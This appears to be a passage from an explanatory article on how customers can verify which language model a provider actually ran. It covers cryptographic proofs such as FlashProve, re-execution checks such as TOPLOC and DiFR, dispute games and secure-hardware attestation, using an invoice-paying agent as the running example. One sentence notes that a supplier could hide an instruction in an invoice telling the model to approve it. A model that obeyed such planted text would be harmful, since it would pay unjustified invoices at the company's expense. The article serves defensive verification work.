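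For inputs from −2 to 2, the ReLU table has the pairs (−2,0), (−1,0), (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2). The verifier turns each pair into a single number by adding the input to a random multiple of the output. If the multiple is 10, the table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22. Suppose a layer applies ReLU to 1, −2 and 1. The prover's pairs become 11, −2 and 11, and the prover commits to how often it used each table entry: once for −2 and twice for 11. The verifier then picks a random *z* and checks that

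1/(*z* − 11) + 1/(*z* + 2) + 1/(*z* − 11) = 1/(*z* + 2) + 2/(*z* − 11)

If a prover claimed that ReLU(−2) = 1, its pair (−2,1) would become 8. The left side would then contain 1/(*z* − 8), which no set of counts on the right could match except for a very unlikely choice of *z*. Both sides are sums, so the sum-check protocol can handle them too. Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve*, a public code repository, contains a proof system that combines sum-checks with lookups of this kind.

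Lookups also deal with the rescaling step. To show that 4,440 becomes 44, the prover writes 4,440 = 100 × 44 + 40 and uses a table to show that the remainder is between 0 and 99.

### Removing the back-and-forth

A bank wouldn't want to exchange messages with the provider for every invoice, and an insurer checking the same reply a year later would have to repeat the exchange. But the random numbers can't be fixed in advance. If the prover had known that the verifier would pick 3, it could have claimed a sum of 36 and sent 14 + 12*a* − 4*a*². This adds up to 14 + 22 = 36 and has the correct value of 14 at *a* = 3, so the prover could have done the rest of the proof honestly and the verifier would have accepted a false answer.

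Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a way round this in 1986. In the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover obtains each random number by hashing the commitment, the prompt, the reply and all the messages so far. The prover has to settle on S₁ before it can learn the number, and any change to S₁ produces a different number. The verifier recomputes the hashes and then makes the same checks as before.

A dishonest prover can still try many versions of S₁ in private and keep one that happens to work, so designers have to allow for many attempts. Song allows for 2^64 attempts and aims to keep the total chance of success below 2^−40.

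The proof is a file that anyone can check at any time, so the bank doesn't need a panel of validators to vouch for it.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on 2 November. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters for each token (a unit of text, often a short word or part of a word). According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the team used a version that a third party had compressed to four bits per weight.

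Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives detailed figures, which are the developers' own measurements:

- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Infobae adds that the provider must then repeat it.
- The prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, with 24 CPU cores. It streams the weights through in layer-sized segments, so a single 80 GB GPU is enough, together with about 290 GB of ordinary memory.
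- A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 MB. The customer also downloads a 6.5 MB commitment.
- Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads and 21 seconds on one thread, so a powerful server is barely faster than a single core.

At this speed, making the proof for 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds, so checking takes longer than proving, though on much cheaper hardware. The developers also compared the prover with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time on average and 94 times at the heaviest load. Without a proof, the same 1,024 tokens need only about a tenth of a second of GPU time. Checking a proof lets the bank verify the answer without a GPU or the provider's secret weights, but it saves no time over running the model on a GPU.

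Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the 72-times overhead is relative to prompt processing. Models read a prompt in bulk but write a reply one token at a time, which usually takes more GPU time per token. The overhead on a complete request, including the reply, would therefore probably be lower.

The main benchmark checked only one generated token per request. Checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference in speed. This makes sense because a single pass over the finished text already gives the model's preferred next token at each position.

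Anthropic acknowledges several limits on FlashProve, Infobae reports. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, works only for mixture-of-experts models, and covers only deterministic decoding, in which the model always writes its highest-scoring token. It hides the weights but not the architecture. The time taken to make a proof could also reveal something about the weights, and this version doesn't protect against that. The GitHub repository describes the code as an unmaintained research artefact, Ticong notes, and Anthropic has not announced any plan to use it in its commercial services.

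### What a million-token run would cost

Agents use far more than 1,024 tokens. Suppose the purchasing agent uses a million tokens to process a month of invoices. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 would need about two and a half hours to make the proofs. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, the proofs would cost less than $8. Ordinary prompt processing of the same tokens would take around two minutes of GPU time.

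If the run were split into pieces of 1,024 tokens, it would need 977 proofs totalling about 18 GB. The bank would need 4.6 hours to check them one after another on 24 threads. This is slow and clumsy, but it wouldn't be unreasonable for checking a month of $50,000 payments.

However, the proofs would be for the wrong computation. When the agent decides about an invoice at token 500,000, the model uses text from earlier in the run, such as the supplier list or an email from the warehouse. If someone cuts the run into 977 pieces, each proof covers the model running on at most 1,024 tokens, so it could be a valid proof of a reply that the agent never gave. Even if the agent makes many shorter calls to the model, each call usually includes the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools and the history so far. 1,024 tokens is roughly 750 English words, and the company's payment policy alone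 might be longer.

A longer proof would also cost more per token, because a standard attention layer compares each token with every earlier one. Processing a million tokens together takes about 500 billion comparisons, but splitting them into 977 separate pieces reduces that to about 500 million. Eight dollars is therefore a lower bound, and the actual cost is probably much higher.

For now, a company could have the model answer one short final question, such as whether an invoice with certain details meets certain conditions, and ask for a proof that the model gave that answer. The proof would not cover how the agent collected the details.

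### Other proof systems

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) describes a proof system for language models that needs no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) says that zkGPT covers only a single token, and claims to present the first system that proves every token of a generated reply. *NANOZK* proves each layer of the model separately. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports the launch of Attestable, a company with a similar product.

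| System | What it proved | Speed | Proof size | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, integer version | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | Its developers; public code |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | — | Reported by FlashProve's developers |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, from Google | 53 to 77 tokens a second on one H100 | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | Attestable; unpublished code |
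| DeepProve | All tokens of a reply | — | — | Its developers; public code |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, one token | Under 25 seconds a proof | — | Its developers |
| NANOZK | Each layer separately | — | Constant for each layer | Its developers |

All the figures come from people with an interest in one of the systems. The VerInf time comes from the team behind a faster competitor. If the hardware was comparable, FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast on the same model, and VerInf would need over a year and a half for a million tokens.

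FlashProve has a higher token rate than Attestable, but the two are about equally fast after roughly adjusting for their different models. FlashProve's 110 tokens a second, at 17 billion active parameters each, make about 1.9 trillion parameters a second. Attestable's figures work out at 1.6 to 2.4 trillion if Gemma uses all of its 31 billion parameters for every token. Attestable has not published its code, according to Infobae, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement or look for mistakes. Access to the code matters more for a proof system than for most software, because leaving out a necessary check can make the system faster.

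### How a cryptographic check can be wrong

If a programmer forgot to include the rescaling step's lookup, which keeps the remainder between 0 and 99, the prover could write 4,440 = 100 × 60 − 1,560 and claim that the result is 60 instead of 44. The equation is true and every remaining check would pass, so the verifier would accept a wrong calculation. Engineers call a proof with a gap like this under-constrained. Honest users never encounter the gap, because their software always calculates the proper remainder.

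Such bugs have been common. In 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues surveyed 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use SNARKs, the family of short proofs to which zkSNARKs belong. Most of the bugs they found in circuits, the equations that encode a computation for the prover, were missing constraints. The survey gives no failure rate for proofs of inference, because most of these systems served blockchains and were much simpler than a language model, but a circuit for a large model has many more places where a constraint could be missing.

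In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found a more fundamental problem with the Fiat–Shamir transform. Cryptographers usually prove that it is secure by assuming that the hash function's outputs are perfectly random. Real hash functions are fixed programs, and researchers already knew of artificial protocols that failed for this reason. The 2025 paper showed that a standard and widely used kind of proof can fail too. Whichever hash function the designers choose, an attacker can write a program for which the verifier accepts a false result. The attacker can make this program behave exactly like an honest one, so testing its outputs would not reveal the attack.

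The attack needs a program written for the purpose, and it does not show that anyone can forge a proof for Llama 4 Maverick. But it affects who should write the circuit. If the provider supplies both the circuit and the proofs, the bank has to trust the circuit. A public circuit that other people have examined would be safer.

FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to prove that honest proofs pass, that false ones fail except with negligible probability (soundness), and that proofs don't reveal the weights. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, according to Help Net Security. The fast verifier, meant for everyday use, is a separate C++ program without that guarantee. The two agreed on every test proof. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes but less so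 about attacks, since an attacker would look for a proof that nobody had tested. The Lean verifier would be worth waiting for if a $50,000 payment were in dispute.

The prover has no formal guarantee either. This matters less for soundness, because a bug in the prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim. But such a bug could expose the provider's weights, since the prover adds the random masks that hide them.

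Lean also can't check whether the theorem means what the team intended. If the formal statement had left out the prompt, Lean would still have accepted a valid proof, but the proof would only have shown that the model gives this reply to some prompt. The team does not promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code describe the same system. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code, and the repository includes a visual tool to help.

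Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by a co-author of FlashProve, describes how this worked on another set of protocols. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote Lean proofs for about 30 pages of dense mathematics, and the process exposed an error in the claim that one protocol revealed nothing at all. The protocol could reveal a negligible amount, and the guarantee held only against a verifier that followed the rules. People still had to compare the formal statements with the English versions to check that they matched the intended meaning.

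### The proved model and the served model

Even a faultless FlashProve proof covers only the integer version of a model. Providers normally run the floating-point version, which doesn't always give the same text. Integer addition gives the same sum in any order, but floating-point addition may not, because it rounds the results. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds 4 and 4 first and then adds 1,000, it rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real models keep more digits but carry out billions of additions, and GPUs may order them differently depending on what else they are processing. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one comes first, and the rest of the reply may then be different.

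Ticong, who examined FlashProve's technical documentation for the news site eWeek, reports a test on 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference. None matched the integer model's highest-scoring token at every position, so an honest provider that served the floating-point model and attached FlashProve proofs would have failed on all 192. The researchers scored these replies without making full cryptographic proofs.

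The two versions may be very similar despite this result. If they agreed on 99% of tokens, a 500-token reply would match in full only 0.7% of the time, so one or two matches out of 192 would be typical. But a customer who required an exact match could not tell an honest provider from one that had substituted a cheaper model.

FlashProve has a more flexible scoring policy that accepts some tokens other than the integer model's first choice. Ticong notes that acceptance under this policy depends on the configured limits and does not establish how the text was generated. Looser limits accept a larger share of honest replies, but also more replies from a cheaper model, since a decent small model often chooses the same next word as a large one. A provider could avoid the problem by serving the integer model itself, without random sampling. Its customers would then get slightly different answers,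 and the provider would lose any speed advantage of its usual software.

Song also raises a privacy problem. When a near-tie prevents an honest provider from producing a proof, the failure reveals something about the model's hidden calculations. Someone who sent enough prompts could collect these failures and learn from them. Song's own design proves the floating-point computation directly and allows a small rounding error in each operation. To reduce the amount of computation, the prover proves only a random sample of the operations.

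Song's tolerances produced no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations across five models. Proofs still take a lot of computation. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has fewer than a billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time, with a looser error bound of 2^−20. Song is an independent researcher, and nobody else has confirmed these measurements. The fastest version also lacks a complete proof that it hides the weights.

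Sampling also weakens the guarantee. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch a provider that sends whole requests to a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the text by a provider that has done the full computation. The settings protect customers well against paying for one model and receiving another, but one altered token in the invoice decision could turn "refuse" into "pay". A company worried about that would need every token of the decision checked exactly, which FlashProve can do if the provider serves the integer model.

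### What a valid proof leaves unsaid

The verifier learns that the reply came from the model behind a certain commitment, but can't tell from the commitment whether this is the model the company thinks it bought. Ticong points out that customers need to get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity. A provider that supplied both the commitment and the proofs could commit to the cheap model, label it as the expensive one, and still produce valid proofs.

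An independent evaluator could test a model, publish the results next to the model's commitment, and let customers match later proofs to the tested model. Infobae lists this among the uses that Anthropic suggests. The proof would then link the invoice decision to the evaluation, but the company's confidence in the model's safety would still depend on the quality of the evaluator's tests.

A proof also covers only the token positions selected for checking, so a proof about the first line of a reply is no evidence about the last. It does not show that the prompt is true either. If the supplier hides an instruction in the invoice telling the model to approve it, and the model follows it, the provider can still prove that the model gave the approval. The proof would be just as valid if the model approved the invoice without detecting that it charged twice for one delivery.

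## Checking by running the computation again

Anyone who has a copy of the model can check an answer without a mathematical proof. They run the model on the same invoice and instructions, then compare the result with what the provider returned. SETI@home used this method, called re-execution. It is harder with language models, because two machines that run the model correctly often return different text. A company might hope to recognise the model from its replies before paying for a second run.

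### What the replies reveal

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to detect model substitution. They simulated the substitutions with open models, so their results aren't evidence against any particular provider. They first trained classifiers to tell a model's writing from that of a copy with its weights compressed to eight bits, but the classifiers were only 48% to 52% accurate, about what guessing would give. The same kind of classifier had earlier distinguished entirely different models with about 98% accuracy, so text can reveal that kind of substitution.

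Exam scores didn't help much either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model for its name reveals the model family at best, and a hidden instruction can change the answer.

Cai and colleagues also tried a statistical test that compares a sample of replies with a sample from the real model. It had some success when the provider had replaced a large model completely. When the provider swapped the model for only 20% of requests, the test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false positive rate for an honest provider.

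Newer tests are better, but their results are still ambiguous. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a method that flagged 78% of swaps to a different base model and only 8% of small changes in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. But the method also flagged 61% of changes to the same model's reasoning effort, so an alarm does not necessarily mean that another model replied. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares services with fingerprints of the models they claim to run. These fingerprints come from a reference service, which the auditor has to trust.

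A bad reply may also have an innocent cause. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that for weeks kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens. Some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The strongest evidence in the audit by Cai and colleagues came from log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. Providers can withhold them. An auditor also needs the model's weights to know what the values should be, and with the weights can rerun the model anyway.

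### Why two honest machines disagree

Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and ran the same open models themselves, always taking the highest-scoring token. The services' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own runs.

The cause is the floating-point rounding described earlier. Several things change the order of the additions:

- Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch. The software splits up long sums differently for large and small batches, so the result for one invoice can depend on how busy the server is.
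- Different chips have different numbers of processing units and divide the work among them differently. Splitting a model across several GPUs changes the order again, and so can a software update.
- Reading a finished reply in bulk uses different routines from writing it token by token, so a checker doesn't repeat quite the same arithmetic.
- In a mixture-of-experts model, each part can take only so many tokens at once. Other customers' tokens can affect which part handles a given word.

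A near-tie between two tokens is then enough to change the rest of the reply. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt through the same software 1,000 times, with the model, Qwen-3-235B, always choosing its top token. The runs produced 80 different replies.

In September 2025 Thinking Machines proposed batch-invariant kernels as a remedy. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, and these kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Karvonen and colleagues note that if the model, the software and the type of chip are also the same, the results are identical and a checker can simply test for equality. The software runs somewhat slower because it can no longer use whichever order suits the current load, and validators with a different type of GPU can't take part.

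Gensyn, the company behind Verde, addresses rounding differences between hardware with "reproducible operators", which fix the order of the arithmetic. EigenAI's deterministic inference also aims for exact repeatability. Both require the provider to change how it runs the model, so a customer checking an ordinary commercial service needs a comparison that allows for rounding differences.

### TOPLOC: comparing the largest numbers

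*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest numbers inside the model, because they barely change when machines do the arithmetic in a different order. Rounding affects small values most. When two nearly equal numbers cancel, for example, one machine may get exactly zero and another a tiny remainder.

The method relies on how computers store these numbers. The common bf16 format records a power of two and a position between that power and the next, with the gap divided into 128 equal steps. The number 5 is 32 steps above 4, and 5.03125 is 33 steps above 4. If two machines get 5 and 5.03125, they agree on the power and differ by one step.

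1. After every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer and notes their positions.
2. It finds a number *m* for which all 128 positions leave different remainders when divided by *m*. It then constructs a polynomial that passes through the 128 pairs of remainder and value, and sends the polynomial and *m* to the validator.
3. The validator runs the model over the prompt and the finished reply, and picks out its own 128 largest values.
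4. It puts its own positions into the provider's polynomial and compares the results with its own values.
5. It rejects the reply if more than 90 of the 128 disagree on the power of two. It also rejects if, among the rest, the mean difference is more than 10 steps or the median more than 8.

The polynomial saves space because nobody has to send the positions. It has 128 coefficients of two bytes each, and the whole fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for the full set of values from Llama 3.1 8B.

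Ong and colleagues at Prime Intellect tested this on two types of GPU and three implementations of attention. In honest runs, at most 28 of the 128 values disagreed on the power of two, and the mean difference never exceeded 6.3 steps. The method told four models apart every time over 2,000 prompts. It also detected three hidden instructions, including one to advertise a vitamin supplement, and caught 16-bit arithmetic passed off as 32-bit. However, the researchers chose the thresholds after looking at error statistics from their own tests, so the perfect score needs confirming on fresh data.

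Checking is faster than generating because the validator can process the whole finished reply at once. Ong and colleagues put the speedup at up to 100 times, while Karvonen and colleagues say 3 to 5 times is typical in practice.

TOPLOC has trouble detecting smaller changes. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and they did not test compression of the cache that stores a model's intermediate results for earlier text. Karvonen and colleagues judged that TOPLOC's single threshold does not successfully detect compressed weights.

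A more basic weakness is that the provider can have a small model write the reply and the large model only read it. If the small model writes "pay", the large model still produces a genuine fingerprint when it processes that text, but the fingerprint doesn't show that the large model would have made the same decision. Customers could also abuse the method by searching for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors, which would make an honest provider fail the check and could cost it any deposit it had at stake.

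### DiFR: comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues check the model's choice of tokens. Models usually pick at random among the likely tokens, so a dishonest provider can attribute almost any reply to chance. That excuse no longer works if the provider and verifier agree on a random seed, a number from which both computers generate the same "random" numbers.

Suppose the model gives "pay" a score of 2.0 and "refuse" a score of 1.8. Common software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. If the seed gives 0.1 for "pay" and 0.6 for "refuse", the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, and the model writes "refuse". The verifier's scores may differ slightly, say 2.01 and 1.79, but the same random numbers bring its totals to 2.11 and 2.39, so it also gets "refuse". If the provider reported "pay", the verifier would record a gap of 0.28 between its two totals.

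Honest machines agreed on more than 98% of tokens in the tests. The verifier averages the gap over many tokens and compares it with the average from honest runs. The number of tokens required depends on the change and on how much the hardware varies:

| Change by the provider | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with different GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to four bits | 100 to 500 tokens | A few thousand tokens |
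| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 tokens | A few thousand tokens |
| Cache compressed to eight bits | 1,000 to 5,000 tokens | Detected |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | At most a few thousand tokens | Not reliably detected |

Honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, vary more. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change.

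The method needs so many tokens because a slightly degraded model usually produces the same tokens as the original. It is therefore better at detecting a provider that compresses its model for every request than one that does so for a single reply. A 200-token decision about an invoice may be too short to show a subtle change, and a provider that cheats on one request in a hundred would be harder to detect because most of its output would be genuine.

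A verifier without the seed can measure how unlikely the tokens are on average. Detecting changes such as compression this way takes about 5 to 10 times as many samples as the seeded comparison, and a provider can avoid detection by adjusting the temperature until the average matches the expected value. This adjustment did not defeat the seeded comparison.

Karvonen and colleagues also developed a variant, Activation-DiFR, in which the provider sends a compressed copy of the model's internal values. It detected four-bit weights using two tokens, and it needed 25% to 75% less data than existing fingerprints for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, it can't show how the provider chose the words.

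The seeded method needs no change to vLLM. Customers who can set a service's temperature to zero don't need a seed. But the verifier must have the weights, so a customer of a closed model would have to rely on the provider or on an auditor who has access to them.

### Opening a small part of the computation

TOPLOC and DiFR validators still run the whole model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this. The provider commits to the entire computation, then reveals a small, randomly chosen part. The researchers are at Offchain Labs, the University of Tartu and the City University of New York.

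The commitment is a Merkle tree. The provider hashes the values in groups, then hashes pairs of the resulting hashes, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. To reveal one of a million values later, the provider sends it with 20 neighbouring hashes, from which the verifier recomputes the root. One tree holds the model's weights, and a trusted party must publish its root after training. A second tree holds the trace, which is the value of every neuron while the model processed this request.

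1. The provider sends its answer and the root of the trace.
2. The verifier sends a random number. This selects one neuron in the output layer, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
3. For each neuron on this path, the provider opens its value, the values of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
4. The verifier recalculates each neuron on the path and rejects the answer if any value is wrong.

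A neuron with inputs of 4, 1 and 3 and weights of 0.5, −1 and 2 has a weighted sum of 2 − 1 + 6 = 7, which ReLU leaves at 7. If the trace has 9, the provider has not run the committed model. The provider must commit before it sees the random number, or it could correct the values on that path alone. Each check starts from the provider's own inputs, so rounding differences do not build up from layer to layer.

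Checking isolated neurons would be simpler but less effective. Two related models behave similarly in their early layers, so a check there would often miss a swap between them. Checking a full path tests every layer and ends at the prompt, which the provider can't alter.

Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights are very similar, on 25 texts. Average differences along the paths ranged from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge traces by adjusting the internal values to fit a chosen output. Over about 3.5 million paths, none of these forgeries came within 0.37 of the true values. This is good evidence that the attacks they tried don't work, but they acknowledge that stronger ones may exist.

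The more paths the verifier opens, the more likely it is to catch an error. If a fraction *p* of all paths would expose the error, a verifier that opens *k* independently chosen paths has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of catching it. For *p* = 5%, opening 60 paths gives about a 95% chance. If the computation used a different model, nearly every path should fail the check, so opening one may be enough.

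A provider that runs the right model but tampers with one neuron is much harder to catch. Each path visits one neuron per layer, so it has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the altered neuron in a layer of 4,096. A 50% chance of detection would take about 2,800 paths, and a 99% chance about 18,900. At roughly 3.4 MB per path, 2,800 paths come to more than 9 GB unless the openings overlap. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection against such attacks on language models as an open problem. Like Song's sampled proofs, their method is useful for detecting that a provider has substituted a cheaper model, but not for detecting a single altered decision.

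The main advantage is speed. On one consumer GPU, committing to a trace of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds and verifying it took 12.4 milliseconds. An older cryptographic system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it, although the proof was only 183 KB. FlashProve has since narrowed that gap considerably, and it also hides the weights, whereas every path in the new method reveals some of them.

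Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem*, a promotional article about the paper, concedes that customers give up certainty about each request, but argues that repeated checks and a real penalty will deter a rational provider. That seems plausible for a provider that wants to save a little on each of millions of requests.

### Test questions that the provider can't see

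Pal and colleagues, mostly from the company Ritual, do the checker's computation in advance. Their method is for customers who already hide their prompts from the provider, for instance by splitting the data between two servers so that neither can read it.

A trusted party first runs the model on many random sequences of three tokens and publishes the scores. The customer inserts the three tokens of one sequence at random positions in the prompt and masks them so that they don't affect the real text. The provider can't tell which tokens are the test. If their scores differ substantially from the published ones, the provider used another model. Honest runs differed by at most 10.9 in total, while a single step of extra training changed the scores by at least 471.

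A provider can skip part of the prompt and still pass this check. With 128 real tokens and three test tokens, a provider that leaves out one token at random has a 98% chance of leaving out a real one and passing. To prevent this, Pal and colleagues mix one of 100 secret noise patterns into the real tokens and train a small predictor to recognise the pattern in the output. A provider that skips a token has at most a 1% chance of guessing the right pattern.

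The predictor is about 99% accurate, but the customer accepts a run only if the predictor is right at every position. If its errors were independent, the customer would accept an honest 128-token run only about 28% of the time. To avoid rejecting honest providers, the customer would have to allow some errors, which would also make cheating easier.

The check adds little computation only for someone who already accepts the overhead of keeping the prompt private. With the prompt split between two servers, Llama-2-7B took 22 seconds to produce one token and 38 minutes to produce 100. This was about 15 times as fast as zkLLM, but FlashProve makes proofs far faster than that. The arrangement also fails if the two servers collude, because together they can read the prompt and find the test tokens.

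### A dispute over a billion steps

Another way to save work is to check in full only when somebody objects. This is the refereed delegation described earlier, which Verde applies to neural networks. In a version by Anchuri and colleagues, each step computes the value of one neuron. For Llama-2-7B, their commitment covers about 790,000 values per token, so a text of about 1,300 tokens involves a billion steps.

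Suppose the provider claims that the model wrote "pay" on the invoice, but a challenger runs the same model and gets "refuse". Each party commits to the trace of its computation with a Merkle tree. Beside each value in the trace, each party also records a hash of all the values before it. If the two parties' entries match at some step, their computations up to that step must match too. Without the hash, the traces could differ early and still agree on a later value by chance.

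Suppose the computation has 2^30 (1,073,741,824) steps and the provider first cheated at step 700,000,000. Both parties open their entries at the midpoint, and the referee checks whether they match.

| Round | Step compared | Entries | The first difference lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 536,870,912 | Match | 536,870,912 and 1,073,741,824 |
| 2 | 805,306,368 | Differ | 536,870,912 and 805,306,368 |
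| 3 | 671,088,640 | Match | 671,088,640 and 805,306,368 |
| 4 | 738,197,504 | Differ | 671,088,640 and 738,197,504 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 30 | — | — | 699,999,999 and 700,000,000 |

Each round halves the range, so 30 rounds leave a single step. The parties agree on that step's inputs but disagree on its output. They open the neuron's inputs and weights, and the referee does the multiplications and additions. This may involve a few thousand numbers, but the referee needs neither a GPU nor the rest of the model. Whoever has the wrong result loses. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the correct claim always wins if at least one party is honest.

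Designers can choose the size of a step. If each step were a whole matrix multiplication, the computation would have far fewer steps, so the dispute would take fewer rounds, but the referee would have to do more arithmetic at the end.

Rounding is more dangerous here than in the other methods. If two honest parties add the same numbers in a different order, the search will lead to the first sum on which they differ, and the referee will rule against whichever party used a different order from its own. The parties could agree to ignore small differences, but then a cheat could introduce small errors at every step and let them add up. This is why reproducible operators matter so much for Verde. According to the Arbitrum Foundation, the blockchain network Arbitrum One settles disputes with the same kind of search, but blockchain programs are built to give identical results on every machine.

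### What the honest challenger needs

An answer that nobody disputes stands, so the method needs one honest party that is able to object.

To rerun the computation, a challenger needs the full prompt, not just a hash of it, along with the weights, the random seed and the exact software version. The company may not want to show its invoices to strangers, and the provider may not want to show the weights to anyone. For a closed model, the only possible challengers may be a few auditors the provider has approved, which is close to the arrangement the network was supposed to replace.

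A challenger must also be able to afford the computation. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 200 GB even at four bits per weight, so it needs at least three 80 GB GPUs. A small supplier may correctly suspect a mistake but be unable to produce the trace that would prove it. Even a challenger with the hardware may decide that checking is not worth the money. Deposits and rewards are meant to solve this incentive problem.

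Finally, the challenger has to finish its own run and lodge an objection before the challenge window closes. If each of the 30 rounds allows an hour for a reply, the dispute can last more than a day, and a party that misses a deadline normally loses. The challenger might miss one because its computer crashes or because the blockchain that acts as referee is congested. A provider with $50,000 at stake might also pay to keep the challenger's messages off the blockchain. The bank should therefore hold the payment until the window has closed and any dispute is over, because the referee can't recover money that has already left the account, even if it finds that the answer was wrong.

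## Relying on attestations from secure hardware

A company that pays hundreds of invoices a week may not want to hold each payment until a challenge window closes. With hardware attestation, the bank receives evidence with the model's reply and can check it without a GPU or a copy of the weights, but the bank has to trust the company that made the chip.

The method needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the rest of the machine never has. It also detects tampering and signs a hash of the software loaded at the start, called a measurement.

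### The invoice's route through the hardware

Suppose the AI provider runs its model on a rented server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU.

1. The provider starts a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a separate computer, in the protected area.
2. The processor hashes the software as it loads, which gives the measurement.
3. The software asks the GPU to prove its identity, and the two agree on encryption keys.
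4. The software loads the model and compares a hash of the weights with an expected value built into its own code. Without this step, the measurement would cover the program but not the model.
5. The software creates a key pair. The processor signs a report containing the public key, the measurement and a random number chosen by the company, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
6. The company checks that certificates link the signature to Intel, that Intel has not revoked them, and that the measurement is the expected one. It then encrypts the invoice with the public key and sends it.
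7. The software decrypts the invoice and passes it to the GPU. It signs the model's reply, "pay", with its private key.

The bank can repeat the checks on the report and then check the signature on the reply. If all of these pass, the reply came from the measured software, as long as the hardware works as intended.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out the details of step 3 for NVIDIA's H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. The checking software collects five certificates that lead from the GPU to NVIDIA, but uses its own copy of the last one in case someone has tampered with the driver. It checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. The GPU then signs a report containing 64 records, most of them hashes of firmware and settings. The software compares these with "golden" values from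 another NVIDIA service and rejects the GPU if any record doesn't match.

Data on its way to the GPU passes through ordinary memory that the server's owner can read, so the sender has to encrypt it first. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 system encrypted the contents of commands but left some of the accompanying bookkeeping data exposed. Someone who controls the server could alter this data to reorder, repeat or skip commands. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. Most of the system is closed, so outsiders can't easily look for similar gaps.

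The GPU's protection also depends on the virtual machine that configures it, which runs on the processor. Anyone who breaks into that virtual machine can undermine the GPU's protection too.

### The cost in speed

Most of the extra work is encrypting data and commands sent to and from the GPU. The model's arithmetic runs at about the same speed, so the slowdown depends mainly on how the provider runs the model.

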